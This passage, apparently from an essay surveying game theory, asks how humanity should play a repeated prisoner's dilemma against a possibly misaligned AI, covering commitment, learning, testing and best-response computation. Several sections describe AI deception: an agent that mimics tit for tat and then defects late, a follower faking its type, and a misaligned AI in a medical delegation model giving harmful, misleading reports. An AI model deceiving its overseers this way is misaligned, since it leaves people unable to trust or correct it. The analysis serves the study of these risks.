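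Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, make the same complaint about tit for tat and propose a different measure, which compares what a player earned with what another strategy would have earned once the opponent had reacted to it. Two tit-for-tat players do well by this measure. A learner can achieve low regret of this kind only under certain conditions, including limits on how much the opponent's strategy depends on the distant past. Some such limit seems unavoidable, since a learner that defects even once against grim trigger, just to experiment, permanently loses the opponent's cooperation.

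The no-regret requirement has some justification even here. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms* proves that no other algorithm does at least as well as a no-swap-regret one against every possible opponent and clearly better against some. Permanent defection is Pareto-optimal in this sense. Demanding f = 1/2 earns more than permanent defection against a paperclip maximiser, but less against an agent willing to be exploited, from which permanent defection gets 3 per round. Humanity should give up permanent defection only because it has some idea which agents it is likely to face.

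### Without the no-regret requirement

When the learner may use any algorithm, the best menu is harder to find. The learner no longer has a single threat that works for every purpose, and must check whether some threat exists that would hold each type to the payoff intended for it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a method that comes within ε of the best possible average. If the learner has m moves, the opponent has n and there are k types, the method's running time is

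(mnk/ε)^O(min(mn, k)).

The exponent grows with the smaller of two numbers, the size of the game and the number of types. The paperclip game has two moves for each side, so mn is only 4, and the method stays manageable however many types humanity considers. It becomes impractical when the game is large and there are many types.

They also show that part of the problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method. The hard part is deciding, given a ceiling on each type's payoff, whether any algorithm can hold every type to its ceiling. A fast method for finding the best announcement would therefore have to work quite differently from theirs. The result doesn't rule out such a method, because another approach might avoid this question.

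One such method is for a learner that wants to do as well as possible against the worst type on the list. The learner starts with a very optimistic target and tries to hold every type to the best payoff compatible with that target. If at some point no move can do this, this shows that the target was too high, so the learner lowers it by ε and starts again.

Suppose humanity uses this method against an agent whose P is either 1 or 1.6. It might begin with a target of 3 per round, which would leave the agent with nothing. By defecting, the agent shows that humanity can't hold its payoff that low, and the target then falls to about 2.2, the value of the demand for f = 0.2. From then on, humanity can keep its word, because permanent defection holds either agent to 1.6 or less. In the long run, humanity gets within ε of the best guaranteed average without ever computing that average, and each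 round's calculation is fast.

An agent whose P is only 1 would also push the target down to 2.2, since that gives it 1.6 instead of 1. Humanity therefore gives up its chance of getting 2.5. But it needs to know only which types are possible, not how probable each one is, and a ceiling on P may well be easier to defend than a probability of 80%.

### What the theory takes for granted

The theory also assumes that each side can see the other's mixed moves, meaning the probabilities behind each choice as well as the choice itself. This is a strong assumption about most opponents, but it matters little in the examples above, where humanity announces its schedule and can tell from the agent's moves alone whether the agent has followed it.

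The assumption that the opponent is fully rational seems more doubtful. Collina and colleagues show that working out the best response to an announced algorithm can be computationally hard, even if the algorithm itself runs quickly. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) gives a hardness result for players trying to maximize their payoff against a known learner. A clever announcement is therefore risky, because the agent might not find the response that humanity was counting on. A demand with only one number in it is safer, because the agent only needs to be able to add up its paperclips to respond.

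The theory also does not cover an agent whose program is unreliable. If the agent has a 1% chance of defecting by accident in each round, it will set off permanent defection after 100 rounds on average. Humanity might then prefer to announce a shorter punishment, as long as the agent would still lose more from the punishment than it would gain from a deliberate defection.

A player may be unable to commit to a strategy. In *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024), two equally far-sighted players choose their algorithms simultaneously, and only one of them knows for certain which game they are playing. There is always an equilibrium in which the informed player gets the full value it would get as a leader, but in some games the other player can't get its own leader value in any equilibrium, however long the game lasts. If the informed player's moves would reveal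 too much, it has a reason to choose an algorithm that reveals less.

### Learning the agent's responses instead

*Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents* (Sessa, Bogunovic et al., 2020) assumes less knowledge. The learner has no list of payoffs and moves first in each round. The opponent sees the move and replies according to an unknown rule. The learner then observes the reply and the opponent's type, which may change from round to round.

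Their algorithm, StackelUCB, keeps an estimate of the response rule with a margin of error. For each possible move, it assumes the most favourable reply within the margin, and it gradually shifts towards the moves that look best on that assumption. If a move only looked good because the learner knew little about it, trying it narrows the margin. For common versions of the method, the average loss compared with the best single move in hindsight shrinks towards zero. In tests on traffic routing and wildlife protection, it outperformed the alternatives they tried.

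StackelUCB's guarantee assumes that similar moves and similar types lead to similar replies. It also assumes, more importantly for the paperclip game, that the opponent's reply depends only on its type and the learner's present move. If humanity used StackelUCB round by round against a paperclip maximiser that considers only the current round, it would learn that the agent always defects, and would defect too. Humanity could instead treat each 100-round game as a single move and try a different f each time. But the agent's reply then jumps from full cooperation to full defection at one particular value of f, which fits badly with the assumption that similar moves lead to similar replies. A far-sighted agent also has a reason to refuse demands it would otherwise accept, in the hope of a better offer in the next game.

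*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies that kind of deception, in which a follower consistently behaves like another type. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower can always work out nearly the best payoffs to fake. An agent with a P of 1 would gain 0.6 per round by passing for one with a P of 1.6. Humanity can remove this incentive by announcing one demand and never revising it, but then it can't use anything it learns.

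Even an honest follower can be very hard to learn about. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader that knows nothing about the possible payoffs and faces a newly drawn type of follower in each round. If the leader sees only the follower's moves, its total loss in some small games can be of the order of 2⁶⁴ when each payoff takes 32 bits to write down, because it may have to try an enormous number of strategies before it finds the few that work. If it also learns the follower's type after each round, its total loss grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, apart from smaller factors. Sessa and colleagues' learner also has this information, but humanity usually would not.

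### Delegating a single decision

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, ask how far to rely on an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. They consider a medical decision in which treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The decision maker knows what share of patients need treatment and chooses which further facts about them to show the AI. The AI then reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment. An aligned AI reports truthfully, while a misaligned one tries to do as much harm as possible with a report that must agree with what the decision maker already knows.

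Suppose that 40% of patients need treatment. The payoffs per patient in the best and worst cases are:

| What the AI may see | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A fact that singles out just under 20% of patients | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| A fact that singles out 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 |

In the last row, the fact may identify exactly the patients who need treatment. A misaligned AI can then claim that none of these patients need it and that two thirds of the others do. Together, these claims match the known total of 40%, so the decision maker wrongly treats the other 60% of patients. When the fact singles out fewer than 20% of patients, the AI cannot make a believable case for treating everyone else, and can mislead the decision maker only about the small group.

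The decision maker should show the AI the most informative fact if the weight on the worst case is below 1/3, hedge with the smaller group if the weight is between 1/3 and 1/2, and show the AI nothing if it is above 1/2. One can read this weight as the probability that the AI is misaligned, although the best and worst cases also assume that the facts turn out to be as helpful or as harmful as possible.

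As in the paperclip game, the decision maker asks for less as the doubt grows. But the decision maker chooses only once, so it can't threaten to withdraw cooperation later, and an AI that wants to do harm would not accept a bargain. It can only limit how many patients the AI's report can affect. Humanity is in a better position with an agent whose P might be 1.6, because that agent wants something humanity can give it in the next round.

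## What can be learned about the opponent by playing against it?

If humanity can't bind itself to an announced strategy, it can still try to infer which program it is playing against from the agent's moves. But programs that always cooperate, play tit for tat or play grim trigger will all cooperate for as long as humanity does, so even 99 rounds of mutual cooperation can't distinguish them. Humanity has to defect to tell them apart, and what it loses by doing so depends on which program it is playing against.

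Suppose humanity would normally cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in round 100, which earns 201 against any of the three. The table shows what happens if it also defects in round 1 as a test, and then plays as well as it can against the program in question:

| Agent's program | Total without a test | Total with a test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 201 | 200 | −1 |
| Grim trigger | 201 | 102 | −99 |
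| Always cooperate | 201 | 300 | +99 |

As before, tit for tat returns to cooperation after one round of retaliation for a test defection, while grim trigger never does. Against the unconditional cooperator, humanity gets a payoff of 3 every time it defects.

If only grim trigger and unconditional cooperation are possible, the test raises humanity's expected score when unconditional cooperation has a probability above 1/2. But tit for tat, like grim trigger, responds to the test by defecting in round 2. Suppose humanity cooperates in rounds 2 and 3 so that a tit-for-tat player can return to cooperation. The test then gains 98 points against the unconditional cooperator, loses 1 against tit for tat and loses 101 against grim trigger. If the three programs are equally likely, testing loses humanity a little over a point on average.

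Waiting to test doesn't improve the odds. A test in round 60 would gain 40 points against the unconditional cooperator and lose 40 against grim trigger, so the threshold is still 1/2. The 59 rounds before it provide no evidence about which of the two humanity is facing. Humanity should wait only if it might learn something elsewhere, such as by watching the agent play someone else.

Humanity can correct some mistakes but not others. If it wrongly skips a test, it can still run one in the next round. If it wrongly trusts a permanent defector, it loses one point and can then stop cooperating. But if it wrongly defects against grim trigger, it can never restore cooperation. Testing by cooperating is therefore much safer than testing by defecting. Suppose the agent opens with a defection and then copies humanity's last move. If humanity defects too, both could keep defecting for 100 rounds. A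 single cooperative move would lose humanity one point but start a run of cooperation that leaves it 99 points better off.

The number of points humanity loses by testing the agent also depends on the agent's memory. Consider a program that cooperates unless humanity has defected in the last *m* rounds. After one test defection, humanity can restore cooperation by cooperating for *m* rounds while the program defects. Humanity earns 3 points in total over these *m* + 1 rounds instead of 2 per round, so it loses 2*m* − 1 points. The loss is 1 point against tit for tat, which remembers one round, and 39 points against a language model that punishes any defection in its record of the last 20 rounds.

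Lee, Harper and Fryer (2014), in *The Art of War*, built a player that chooses its first ten moves solely to learn how likely its opponent is to cooperate after each of the four possible results of the previous round. It also checks whether the opponent is a copy of itself. In simulations that flipped 5% of moves at random, ten rounds were enough to distinguish unconditional cooperators and defectors from copies without error. For the opponents hardest to distinguish from copies, the player was right 98% of the time if it accepted a 10% rate of false alarms.

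Exploring made the player slightly worse than a permanent defector at taking over a population of unconditional cooperators, and Lee and colleagues thought it might also hurt the player against tit for tat. The opponents they named did not include grim trigger, which would have stopped cooperating for good after a single exploratory defection.

### Learning a strategy by Bayes' rule

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using. After each of the opponent's moves, it multiplies each probability by the chance of that move under that strategy, then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose humanity gives even odds to tit for tat and to a program that cooperates with probability 95% in every round. After 20 rounds of mutual cooperation, the probability of tit for tat rises to about 74%. If the alternative were grim trigger, which also cooperates until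 the other player defects, the probability would still be 50%.

If humanity gives the agent's true strategy some probability from the start, it can't be badly surprised very often. When the agent's program is deterministic, each move divides the true program's probability by the probability humanity had given that move, so a move that humanity thought at most 50% likely at least doubles it. If the true program starts at 1%, its probability can double at most six times without passing 100%, so humanity can have at most six such surprises. One of them could still come in round 100.

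Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved a more general result for players who are all learning about one another. The game goes on forever, and each player knows its own payoffs and chooses a best response to its beliefs about the others' strategies. The main condition is that any event with positive probability under the players' true strategies also has positive probability under each player's beliefs. A player meets this condition if it gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are using. Game theorists call this a grain of truth.

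Under this condition, the players eventually predict the rest of the game accurately, even without knowing each other's payoffs. Their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, or at least a near-equilibrium in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. Humanity could therefore bypass the problem that an agent's moves don't reveal its utility function. As long as humanity can predict the moves, it doesn't need to know whether they come from the agent's values or from a bug.

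However, the predictions cover only what will happen, not what would have happened if humanity had played differently. Suppose the agent always cooperates but humanity is sure that it plays grim trigger. The two cooperate forever, all of humanity's predictions come true, and humanity never discovers that it could have earned 3 points in every round by defecting.

The theorem is also about the long run, but the paperclip game has only 100 rounds. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, describe the condition on beliefs as quite innocuous in a game of fixed length, where it just ensures that players can apply Bayes' rule. The condition is stronger in an endless game because it also covers events that nobody could observe in a finite time. Humanity can easily meet the condition for 100 rounds, but the game may end before its predictions become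 good.

### When the opponent is learning too

In an endless game, the grain of truth condition is hard to meet if the agent is also a learner, because its strategy then depends on its beliefs about humanity. Kalai and Lehrer gave a simple example in which the condition is met. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until a certain round, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. The players may disagree about which round is likely. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the strategies on this list, its own best response is also on the list, so both players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or, from some round on, defecting forever.

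Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this no longer holds if tit for tat is added to the list. A player who may be facing tit for tat can have good reason to defect once and then return to cooperating, which no strategy on the list does. The best response is then a strategy that the other player has ruled out.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found that the problem is much more general. He first noted that no method of prediction works against every opponent. For any method humanity uses, an opponent could cooperate whenever the method puts the chance of cooperation at 50% or less and defect otherwise, so humanity's forecast would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in every round. To have any hope of learning, humanity must consider only a limited list of strategies the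 opponent might be using.

Nachbar wanted that list of strategies to be impartial, without assuming in advance that the players had already adapted to each other. It might contain every strategy that remembers at most the last ten rounds, or every strategy a computer program could carry out. The same criteria should apply to both players. If a strategy is on the list, trivial variants that swap its moves should be there too, and every strategy that randomises should have a deterministic counterpart. He proved that in many games, no such list lets both players learn to predict every strategy on it and also find their best responses on it.

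The simplest case is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player's best response is a deterministic strategy on the list. The second player could then win every round with a counter-strategy that always shows the opposite side. Since the first player could win half the rounds on average by tossing the coin, the deterministic strategy is a best response only if the first player is practically certain that the second won't use the counter-strategy. Nachbar showed that a player this certain could never learn to predict the counter-strategy. But an impartial list has to include it, because it is the original strategy with its moves swapped.

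If the list consists of all strategies up to some level of complexity, the best response to it will be more complex than any strategy on it. Nachbar concluded only that caution about the opponent does not guarantee success, not that learning must fail or is even likely to fail.

His theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because it excludes games in which one move is always at least as good as the other within a round. We might also expect less trouble there, because a tit-for-tat player does better if its opponent works out what it is doing, whereas a player who becomes predictable in matching pennies loses.

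Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, concluded that in some games, rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs will predict each other wrongly for a positive fraction of the time, whatever learning rule they use. A player who works out what the opponent will do next may change its own behaviour as a result. The opponent may notice and change in turn, which makes the original prediction wrong.

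Doubt about the opponent's utility function can make its behaviour impossible to learn. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain why with matching pennies in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. If a small random amount is added to each player's payoffs, heads and tails will almost never seem exactly equally good to either player. A rational player randomises only when they do, so neither player randomises. But if either learned to predict the other, it would exploit this, and the other would have to change. The argument is strong only in games where being predictable is a disadvantage.

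### A list that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues nevertheless constructed a list of strategies that satisfies the grain of truth condition. It contains every strategy a computer program can carry out, along with the best responses of Bayesian players who take the whole list into account. Such a player can therefore consider opponents as sophisticated as itself.

To make this possible, they gave all the players access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program consults the oracle itself. Some questions would lead to a contradiction if the oracle always gave the same answer, so it answers them at random. For example, a program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle gives each answer half the time,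 the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

The randomness also lets the construction avoid the two impossibility results. The list includes some randomising strategies but not their deterministic counterparts, which Nachbar's result requires. Foster and Young's result requires payoffs that can vary by arbitrary real numbers, which this setting does not allow. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two moves exactly equally good when a player needs to randomise.

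In 2016, Leike and colleagues thought that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately implied convergence for Bayesian players in repeated games. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the original three researchers, found that the earlier paper had not proved this, and supplied the missing construction and proof. They also dropped a supposed requirement that every player know that the others are Bayesian.

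Bayesian players may still fail to learn if they don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who are each almost certain that departing from a fixed routine would reduce their payoff to zero forever. One repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads. The second player loses two thirds of the rounds and could easily do better, but never tries. Humanity would be in a similar position if it wrongly suspected an agent of playing grim trigger and so never tested it.

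Thompson sampling makes players explore. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable it currently considers each one, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players do this, the probability that each is playing nearly a best response approaches 1, even in a game whose rules they had to learn.

But this method handles grim trigger badly. Suppose humanity uses it and assigns 90% probability to grim trigger and 10% to unconditional cooperation. Each time humanity picks a hypothesis, there is a 10% chance that it picks unconditional cooperation and so defects. Mutual cooperation never changes these odds, so after ten picks there is a 65% chance that humanity has defected at least once. If the agent was playing grim trigger, humanity will then learn to defect against it forever. That is a best response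 from then on, so it satisfies the theorem, although humanity has lost nearly everything it could have gained.

The reflective oracle is also hard to obtain in practice. Leike and colleagues proved that a program can approximate one, but its guesses only eventually settle on the right answers, and there is no way to tell when they have. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the critical assumption that all the players use the same oracle. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. It seems much less reasonable for humanity and an unfamiliar agent that wants only paperclips.

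### Choosing from a short list

Humanity can learn faster if it already has a short list of candidates. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, July 2026) analyses opponents that respond only to how often a player has used each move in the last *m* rounds. Tit for tat is such an opponent, with *m* equal to 1, but grim trigger is not, because a single defection makes it defect in every later round.

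If every candidate is deterministic, humanity can find a run of *m* moves to which at least two candidates would respond differently. Playing those moves and observing the agent's response eliminates at least one candidate, and humanity can then repeat the process with the rest. This takes at most roughly *m* times as many rounds as there are candidates. With ten candidates and a memory of five rounds, that is at most about 50 rounds, or half of the paperclip game.

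Identifying the opponent takes longer if the candidates randomise, because a single response may not rule any of them out. Suppose that after some run of moves, one candidate cooperates 50% of the time and another 60%. If humanity repeats the run 20 times, it can expect about 10 cooperative responses if the opponent is the first candidate and 12 if it is the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

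Ahmadi and colleagues therefore look for moves that work well without first identifying the opponent. For each candidate opponent, they find a sequence of 2*m* moves that would do well against it. The first half fills the opponent's memory with the right moves, and the second half takes advantage of the response. They then treat these sequences like slot machines with unknown payouts, using a standard method that tries them all while gradually favouring those that give the best results. A sequence designed for one candidate may also work well against another, and the player can keep using it without ever finding out which opponent it faces.

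If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this method guarantees at least half of the best possible total against the actual opponent, minus a loss of order

√(number of candidates × *m* × number of rounds) + *m*.

The guarantee is only half of the best possible total because it leaves out whatever the player earns while filling the opponent's memory. With ten candidates and a memory of five, the square root is about 71 for a game of 100 rounds. Half of the best total is at most 50, so the guarantee is probably useless for a game that short. For 10,000 rounds, the square root is about 707, and half of the best total can be as high as 5,000.

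The method also needs a "blank" move that gives both sides zero and, after *m* repetitions, returns the opponent to its initial state. The prisoner's dilemma has no such move. Humanity could cooperate for a while to get a forgiving program to cooperate again, but it would receive the lowest payoff in every round in which the agent defected.

### An opponent with something to hide

A rational agent may also behave differently because it knows humanity is learning about it. If it plans to defect late, it has good reason to imitate tit for tat until then, so its early cooperation is little evidence of what it will do at the end.

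Cooperation is evidence only against agents that might have defected by now. Suppose humanity thinks the AI is equally likely to be a partner that always reciprocates or an agent that will defect for the first time in a random one of the 100 rounds. After 50 rounds of cooperation, the probability that the AI is the partner has risen to 67%. If the alternative were an agent certain to wait until round 100, that probability would still be 50%.

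Ahmadi and colleagues compare this kind of deception to a pool shark, who loses on purpose until the opponent is willing to play for money. A learner that relies on averages is especially easy to deceive. Suppose humanity cooperates as long as the agent has cooperated in at least 90% of rounds so far. The agent can cooperate for 90 rounds and then defect in the last ten. Its record is still above 90% when round 100 begins, so humanity cooperates to the end. The agent collects 210 paperclips, while humanity gets 180 points. If humanity had played tit for tat, the agent would have exploited it in only one of those ten rounds.

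Deceiving an opponent that learns is not always profitable. Ahmadi and colleagues measured how much more a player could earn by deceiving a simple learner than by announcing the best fixed strategy, which could include random moves. The learner always chose the move that would have earned it most against the other player's past moves. In games with random payoffs, the advantage of deception was much larger when one side's gain was the other's loss, and consistently small when both sides could gain. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a learner would defect in every round, so nobody could deceive it.

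Humanity would learn more about how the agent plays a last round from the agent's finished games than from the present one. A record of 20 completed games includes 20 last rounds, whereas the first 99 rounds of the present game include none. The record could still mislead humanity if the agent expected humanity to read it and valued its reputation in later games.

### Starting with small stakes

Humanity can also limit what it risks while it learns. The economist Joel Watson studied partnerships in which two sides who are unsure of each other's motives start with low stakes and raise them over time. In the paperclip game, humanity could stake only a little of the disputed substance in the early rounds.

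With the usual payoffs, there is little need to test the agent at low stakes first, because trusting a permanent defector for one round loses only one point. But suppose that being exploited gave humanity −200 points instead of 0, and that the agent is either a tit-for-tat player or a permanent defector. Cooperating in the first round at full stakes would gain humanity 99 points against tit for tat and lose 201 against the defector, so humanity should cooperate only if the probability of tit for tat is above 67%. If humanity plays the first round at one hundredth of the usual stakes, cooperating gains about 97 points against tit for tat and loses only 3 against the defector, so a probability of just over 3% is enough.

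The trial round exposes an agent that always defects or considers only the present round, but not one that plans ahead. An agent that plans ahead gives up a hundredth of a paperclip by cooperating in the trial, and can gain a whole one by betraying humanity later. The smaller the stakes, the more easily the agent can tell that the trial is a test, and the less it gives up by passing.

Raising the stakes too quickly can hide agents that constant stakes would expose. With constant stakes and no known last round, an agent with the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.4 betrays a grim-trigger player at once, because cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 1/2. If the stakes grow by 50% each round, the agent's effective discount factor rises to 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6, so it cooperates for as long as it expects the growth to continue. It looks just like a patient agent until the stakes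 level off.

Raising the stakes gradually can still protect humanity from an agent that this approach fails to expose. With the usual payoffs, suppose the stakes start at one unit and double each round. If the agent betrays humanity in round 5, humanity has earned 2 + 4 + 8 + 16, or 30 units, from the first four rounds and gets nothing in the fifth. Permanent defection would have earned it 31 by then. Whichever round the betrayal comes in, humanity's earlier gains cover all but one unit of the loss. If the stakes rose faster than this, a late betrayal would leave humanity further behind.

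Changing the kind of game may reveal more than changing its size. In *The Life Game*, Cheng, Zuckerman and colleagues had agents play a different randomly generated game in each round. They give the example of an agent that cooperates in a stag hunt, where two hunters do best by catching a stag together, but defects in a prisoner's dilemma. An opponent that met it only in stag hunts would never learn that it defects in the other game. Their program therefore keeps a level of trust for each opponent, and lowers it more if the opponent defects in a game where cooperating was relatively safe. In the paperclip game, humanity could try something similar by starting with a small temptation to defect and increasing it step by step, although a patient agent could wait for the largest temptation before defecting.

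If the number of rounds is known and the stakes only rise, the largest prize comes in the last round, when nothing deters the agent from taking it. Humanity could instead reduce the stakes toward the end, for example by a third in each of the last ten rounds. An agent that expects humanity to keep reciprocating still prefers to wait, because it gains more by betraying humanity one round later as long as the stakes fall by less than half each round. By round 100, the stakes are below 2% of their original level. If humanity scores −200 when exploited at full stakes, a betrayal in the last round now lowers its score by about 3.5 points instead of 202. If the agent was trustworthy all along, humanity gives up about 16 points for this protection.

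## If the opponent's algorithm is fixed and fully known, is the game trivial?

If humanity had a copy of the agent's program, it would not need to test the agent during the game. A test defection against grim trigger loses 99 points in the real game, but humanity could try it on the copy first without losing any. If humanity has everything that determines the agent's moves, including any instructions, context and sampling procedure, and the program wasn't chosen in the expectation that humanity would read it, then humanity is the only one with decisions left to make.

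In *Should I Remember More Than You?*, Levínský, Neyman and Zelený treat this situation as a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision maker whose actions affect what happens next, possibly with some randomness. The AI's utility function does not appear in this model, so two programs that make the same moves after every history have the same best reply, even if their utility functions are opposites. Humanity therefore no longer faces the inference problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

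### Planning against a known program

Against a program that always cooperates, humanity defects every time and collects 300. Against one that always defects, the same strategy collects 100, which is the most anyone can get. Tit for tat is slightly harder, because each of humanity's moves determines the agent's next one. Dynamic programming deals with this by finding the best total for the last round, using it to find the best total for the last two rounds, and so on:

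| Rounds left | Most humanity can still earn if tit for tat is about to cooperate | Most it can still earn if tit for tat is about to defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 100 | 201 | 199 |

With two rounds left and tit for tat about to cooperate, cooperating and then defecting earns 5, one point more than defecting twice. Each earlier round of cooperation adds 2, so humanity can earn 201 over the whole game by cooperating 99 times and then defecting. The same moves achieve the best total against grim trigger, which is also 201.

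This is backward induction again, but humanity doesn't have to assume that anyone is rational or reason about what each player knows about the other's knowledge. It has read the program, so it knows how the program will respond in round 100. Filling in the table takes only 200 comparisons, whereas going through every strategy would be infeasible. Neyman remarks in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that just writing down the number of strategies for the 100-round prisoner's dilemma would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

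The method also works if the program randomises. Suppose the agent copies humanity's last move 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time, and opens with a 90% chance of cooperating. With the usual payoffs, humanity scores one point each time it defects and two points each time the agent cooperates. Cooperating loses humanity one point now, but raises the chance that the agent cooperates in the next round from 10% to 90%, which is worth 1.6 points. Humanity should cooperate through round 99 and defect in round 100, the last round. This earns about 181 points on average, compared with about 122 from permanent defection. If the agent copied humanity's last move less than 75% of the time, humanity should defect throughout.

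These opponents are easy to plan against because little of the past affects their next move. Against a more complicated program, finding a best response may take far too long, and carrying it out may need more memory than the program uses. In an endless game, a best response may be impossible for any computer to follow, or may not exist.

### Programs with a few states

Tit for tat and grim trigger are both finite automata, which are very simple models of a computer. An automaton has a fixed list of states and starts in one of them. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. A program that always cooperates needs one state. Tit for tat needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Grim trigger also needs two, but never leaves its defecting state.

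Levínský and colleagues credit Abreu and Rubinstein with showing in 1988 that, in an endless game with discounting, some best response to an automaton has no more states than the automaton itself. For example, if humanity's discount factor is 0.9, cooperating in every round is a best response to tit for tat and needs only one state. Levínský and colleagues extend this result to automata that choose their moves at random, and find that the best response doesn't need to randomise. They also show that if the agent's moves depend only on the last five rounds, humanity needs to remember only those five rounds. A single response is also best for every discount factor above some threshold, so a very patient player doesn't need to know exactly how patient it is.

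A known last round makes the reply more complicated. An automaton that cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects needs 100 states to count the rounds, unless it can look up the round number.

Finding the best response to a known automaton is usually quick. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that the time required grows only polynomially with problem size if the number of players is fixed. The problem becomes difficult when the number of players can vary.

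Knowing the opponent's automaton can greatly raise a player's score. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, describe one that defects until the other player enters a "password", a particular sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the other player defects. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the password is 20 moves long, half of them cooperative. A player who has read the program earns 10 points while entering the password and 3 points in each of the remaining 80 rounds, for a total of 250. Without reading it, a player faces about a million possible passwords and would probably never get more than 100 points.

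### Searching through 100 rounds

Now suppose the agent can run any program that always produces a move. *On Play by Means of Computing Machines* (Megiddo and Wigderson, 1986) considers this case for games of known length. Another program can always compute a best response, a task that *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (Chen, Tang and Wang, 2017) describes as trivial. If the agent's program is deterministic, humanity can run it against every possible sequence of 100 moves and keep the one with the highest total.

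The game is trivial only for a player with unlimited time. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of moves, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Dynamic programming avoids most of this work against tit for tat, whose next move depends only on humanity's last move, because histories that end with the same move by humanity can be treated as one. It doesn't reduce the work against a program that reacts differently to every history.

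Even checking that the program will always produce a move is difficult, because no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the agent's program a time limit and counting a late move as a defection.

They also show that no faster planning method is likely to work for every program. Suppose the agent treats humanity's first 50 moves as the answer to a logic puzzle with 50 yes-or-no variables, where cooperating means yes and defecting means no. The agent defects during these 50 moves, then checks the answer. If the answer satisfies all the puzzle's conditions, the agent cooperates in the last 50 rounds, and humanity can earn 150 points in them. Otherwise, the agent defects in those rounds, and humanity can earn at most 50.

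Anyone who reads the password program's code can find the password and enter it. This program contains only the conditions that a correct answer must meet. A player can check an answer quickly but may need a long time to find one. A computer could probably solve a puzzle with 50 variables, but a longer game allows a bigger puzzle, and the time that known general methods take can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

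Chen and colleagues use this idea to show that it is NP-complete to decide whether a player can earn at least a given total against a program with a polynomial time limit. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A player who could answer such questions could also find the best response by first working out the highest possible total and then choosing its moves one at a time.

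If the agent can solve such puzzles itself, finding a best response to it is even harder. Chen and colleagues find that this holds at every level of a standard scale of difficulty: finding the best response to a program at one level is a problem at the next level up. To guarantee a best response, humanity would need more computing power than the agent has, and at most one side can have that advantage.

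The problem stays hard even if the agent's memory is limited. Chen and colleagues consider a program with a fixed number of bits of memory, in which a circuit computes the next memory state and the program's next move from its current memory and the other player's last move. They say people typically design game-playing programs this way. Finding a best response to such a program is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. In their proof, the agent's memory tracks the progress of another calculation, and humanity's moves decide which branch that calculation follows. The agent cooperates only if the calculation ends in the right way.

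Carrying out the best response can also take more memory than the agent has. Assuming a plausible conjecture in complexity theory, Chen and colleagues show that for a closely related kind of program, no fixed multiple of the agent's size is always enough. This is consistent with the finding that a best response to an automaton needs no extra states, because a program with N bits of memory can be in 2ᴺ states. Humanity can keep track of the agent's state with N bits of its own, but may need much more memory to work out the best move in that state.

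### Replies that no computer can follow

Search can also fail if the game has no last round. Knoblauch's *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1994) proves that in an endless game scored by long-run averages, some programs have a best response that no program can carry out. Nachbar and Zame's *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) proves that such programs also exist for discounted payoffs, in a large class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma.

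A construction by Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games*, shows how this can happen. Adapted to the paperclip payoffs, it works like this:

1. Number all possible computer programs, and give each one its own number as input. Program n may stop with the output 0, stop with some other output, or run forever.
2. Make every tenth round a test. In test n, humanity should cooperate if program n stops with the output 0, and defect if it stops with any other output. If program n runs forever, either move is acceptable.
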